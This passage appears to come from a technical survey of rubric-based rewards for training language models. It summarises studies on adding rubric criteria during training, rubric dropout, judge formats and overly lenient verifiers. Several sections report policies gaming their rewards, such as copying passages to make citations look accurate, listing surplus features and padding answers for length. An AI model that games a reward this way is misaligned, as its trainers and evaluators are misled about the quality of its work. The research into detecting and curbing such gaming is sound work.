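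### Writing new criteria as the policy changes

A rubric refined before training can only be based on predictions of what the policy will do. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) introduces OnlineRubrics, a method that adds criteria during training. At each step, it pairs eight responses from the current policy with eight from an earlier version. OpenAI's o3-mini looks for differences that the rubric does not cover and turns them into new weighted criteria. After merging duplicates, the method adds about eight criteria to the original rubric for that step.

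The researchers justify this with a bound on how far training can be pulled in the wrong direction. Suppose a complete rubric exists and the rubric in use lacks some of its criteria. Then

size of the gradient error ≤ √(E|∇ log π|²) × total weight of the missing criteria

The bound shrinks when the method adds a missing criterion that belongs in the complete rubric. There is no such guarantee for a criterion that doesn't belong there, and the model writing the criteria cannot determine with certainty which kind it has written.

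They trained one 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy on everyday prompts and another on science and mathematics prompts. The last column below comes from the second policy and the others from the first. All figures are percentages.

| Reward | Held-out rubrics | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, corrected for length | Arena-Hard | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.4 | 30.0 | 28.2 | 50.0 | 34.7 |
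| Direct score, no rubric | 58.8 | 42.2 | 26.9 | 51.0 | 34.5 |
| Fixed rubric by o3-mini | 58.8 | 39.5 | 28.2 | 51.5 | 36.6 |
| Fixed rubric by people | 61.0 | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 | 36.2 |
| Human rubric plus new criteria | 63.2 | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 | 38.1 |

The new criteria helped on every test. However, a fixed rubric written by o3-mini was hardly better than a direct score from o3-mini. It did equally well on one test, worse on another and slightly better on the rest. The comparison is also imperfect, because GPT-4.1-mini applied the rubrics while o3-mini gave the direct scores. Criteria written by people and criteria based on the policy's current behavior had a clearer advantage.

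Much of the improvement on AlpacaEval also came from longer responses. The human rubrics raised the ordinary win rate by 16 points but slightly lowered the length-corrected rate. With new criteria added, the length-corrected gain was 2.2 points. Some of the new criteria penalized answers that list too much, which is the kind of criterion that Mahmoud and colleagues found scarce.

*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to an 8-billion-parameter model that searches the web and writes long, cited reports. Before training, a model runs a search on each question and writes a first rubric from what it finds. During training, GPT-4.1 reads all the policy's reports on a question, along with their search results, and writes two kinds of criteria. Positive criteria reward useful facts or strengths that the rubric had missed, and negative criteria penalize bad habits that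 have appeared, such as copying passages word for word to make the citations look accurate.

The rubric would grow at every step without a limit, so the method discards new criteria on which all the reports get the same score. It ranks the rest by how widely the scores vary and keeps only the top few. Criteria that no longer distinguish between the reports drop out, which directly addresses saturation.

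The policy's average over four research benchmarks rose from 53.9 before reinforcement learning to 65.6 after. This large gain reflects the whole training stage, including separate rewards for searching and citing. It does not show how the same policy would have done with a fixed rubric.

### Hiding part of the rubric at each step

Writing new criteria takes extra model calls. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps the rubric unchanged and ignores a random part of it at each training step. All responses to a prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable. A shortcut that satisfies only one criterion earns no reward whenever that criterion is left out.

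The mathematics explains why this might help. Suppose a response beats the average of its group by an amount δₖ on criterion k, which has weight wₖ. Its total lead is L = Σ wₖδₖ. If each criterion is dropped with probability f, the lead has

mean = (1 − f)L and variance = f(1 − f) Σ wₖ²δₖ²

Two responses might each lead by 1, one because of a single criterion and the other because of ten criteria that contribute 0.1 each. With f = 0.5, both have a mean lead of 0.5, but the standard deviation is 0.5 for the first and only 0.16 for the second. Dropout therefore gives a noisy reward to a response that relies on one criterion and a steadier reward to one that is better in many ways. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition and do not claim to have proved that it causes their results.

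They trained Qwen3 policies with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and used Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much, as the reference judge. The reference judge's scores for the policies on new medical and science prompts are below, in percent. "Late" is the average over steps 400 to 600.

| Policy and prompts | Peak, full rubric | Peak, half dropped | Late, full rubric | Late, half dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
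| 8B, medical | 31.2 | 31.5 | 28.2 | 30.1 |
| 8B, science | 67.5 | 69.8 | 50.4 | 57.4 |
| 4B, medical | 27.9 | 28.8 | 23.2 | 26.2 |
| 4B, science | 63.2 | 63.4 | 41.6 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B, medical | 19.8 | 19.8 | 16.3 | 16.3 |
| 1.7B, science | 50.3 | 52.3 | 34.4 | 37.8 |

Dropout barely changed the peak but reduced the later decline in most cases. The largest policy's science score still fell 16.4 points from its peak by step 600, compared with 21.5 points under the full rubric. Stopping the full-rubric run at its peak would have given a much better policy than continuing the dropout run, but a developer needs a reference judge or a signal like Δ to find the peak.

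On the medical prompts, dropping 20 to 50 percent of the criteria worked at least as well as dropping none, while dropping 60 percent worked slightly worse. The method always keeps at least three criteria, so it would have no effect on a rubric as short as the one for the school letter.

Near-duplicate criteria weaken dropout because at least one copy often remains. If a rubric states a requirement three times and training drops each criterion with probability 0.5, all three are dropped only 12.5 percent of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore grouped criteria with similar wording and dropped each group as a whole, which further improved the late scores at every model size.

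They also tested the opposite approach, which gives more weight to criteria whose marks vary most within a group. On the medical prompts, the 8-billion-parameter policy had a late score of 27.0 under this approach, lower than in any of its other runs. This may be because marks also vary on a criterion the policy is just learning to exploit. The same problem could affect DR Tulu, which uses variation to decide which criteria to keep, although it also writes new criteria against the exploits it finds. Yang and colleagues ran each condition once, so small differences between their scores could be due to chance.

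### Does a more accurate judge train a better policy?

Developers usually choose a judge by its accuracy on a fixed set of responses, but judges with similar accuracy can have very different effects in training. In the Meta and Yale study, the 14-billion-parameter judge with rubrics agreed with the reference judge slightly more often than the 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge did (89.72 versus 89.34). But the reference judge's scores fell sharply for policies trained with the rubric judge and rose sharply for policies trained with the reasoning judge.

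*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* tests the question more systematically. Its researchers trained two small policies, with 1.5 and 1.7 billion parameters, on medical and science prompts. They used two judges and changed one feature of the judging format at a time. To measure the judges' accuracy, they compared the verdicts on each criterion with the majority verdict of three stronger models. A separate GPT-OSS-120B grader scored the trained policies.

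Scoring each criterion from 0 to 10 gave a better policy than true/false marks in 10 of 16 comparisons. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, it was better in 7 of 8, even though the 0-to-10 scores were less accurate in every setting. The finer scale produced fewer ties, so GRPO had more differences to learn from. A somewhat less accurate judge can evidently be more useful if it separates responses that a more accurate judge would score the same.

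The order of the reasoning also mattered. Judges that gave a verdict on each criterion and then explained it produced the best policy, or tied for it, in 12 of 16 settings. Judges that wrote the critique first, as a free-form judge would, usually did worse. The effect was strongest with a 3-billion-parameter judge, perhaps because a small judge writes a mistaken critique and then follows it. These results suggest that asking a weak judge to reason before its verdict does not always help. They are compatible with the Meta and Yale result, where the judges had trained on a strong model's long reasoning.

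Accuracy and usefulness agreed better in the comparison of how many criteria the judge handled at once. Judging all the criteria in one call lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings and gave the worse policy in 10 of 16. Many of the study's differences between policies are no larger than the variation between repeated runs, so the overall pattern is more trustworthy than any single comparison.

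Average accuracy counts all of a reward model's mistakes equally, but training pushes a policy toward the mistakes that raise its reward. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, using a narrow task where a program can compute the true reward exactly. The policy explains why an access-control system allowed or blocked a request, and the program determines which features of the request affected the decision. The researchers trained 4-billion-parameter policies on deliberately flawed versions of the reward and used the exact version to track how well the policies actually performed.

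One flawed version of the reward checked only whether the features the policy cited were enough to justify the decision. The policy learned to cite about eight features when three were enough. Its reward reached 0.940, while its true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the exact reward raised the true score to 0.871. Another flawed version checked only whether the policy named the right decision, which it nearly always did, so the policy learned nothing in 137 of 150 steps. A version that confused closely related features did no harm, because it still ranked better explanations above worse ones.

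Arunkumar and colleagues could predict these outcomes by testing the reward before training and doing a short trial run. The test measures how often the reward gives the worse of two explanations the higher score, and whether its scores tend to be too high or too low. At the same rate of wrong rankings, rewards that scored too high did more than twice as much damage as rewards that scored too low, though the ratio varied between sets of runs.

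Judges that apply rubrics tend to credit criteria wrongly more often than they reject them wrongly, and wrongly crediting is the more harmful mistake. On science prompts, 19.8 percent of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts credited a criterion that Mahmoud and colleagues' panel rejected, while only 4.4 percent rejected one that the panel credited. Two judges with the same overall accuracy could differ greatly in how often they make each mistake, so a developer choosing a judge for training should count the two separately.
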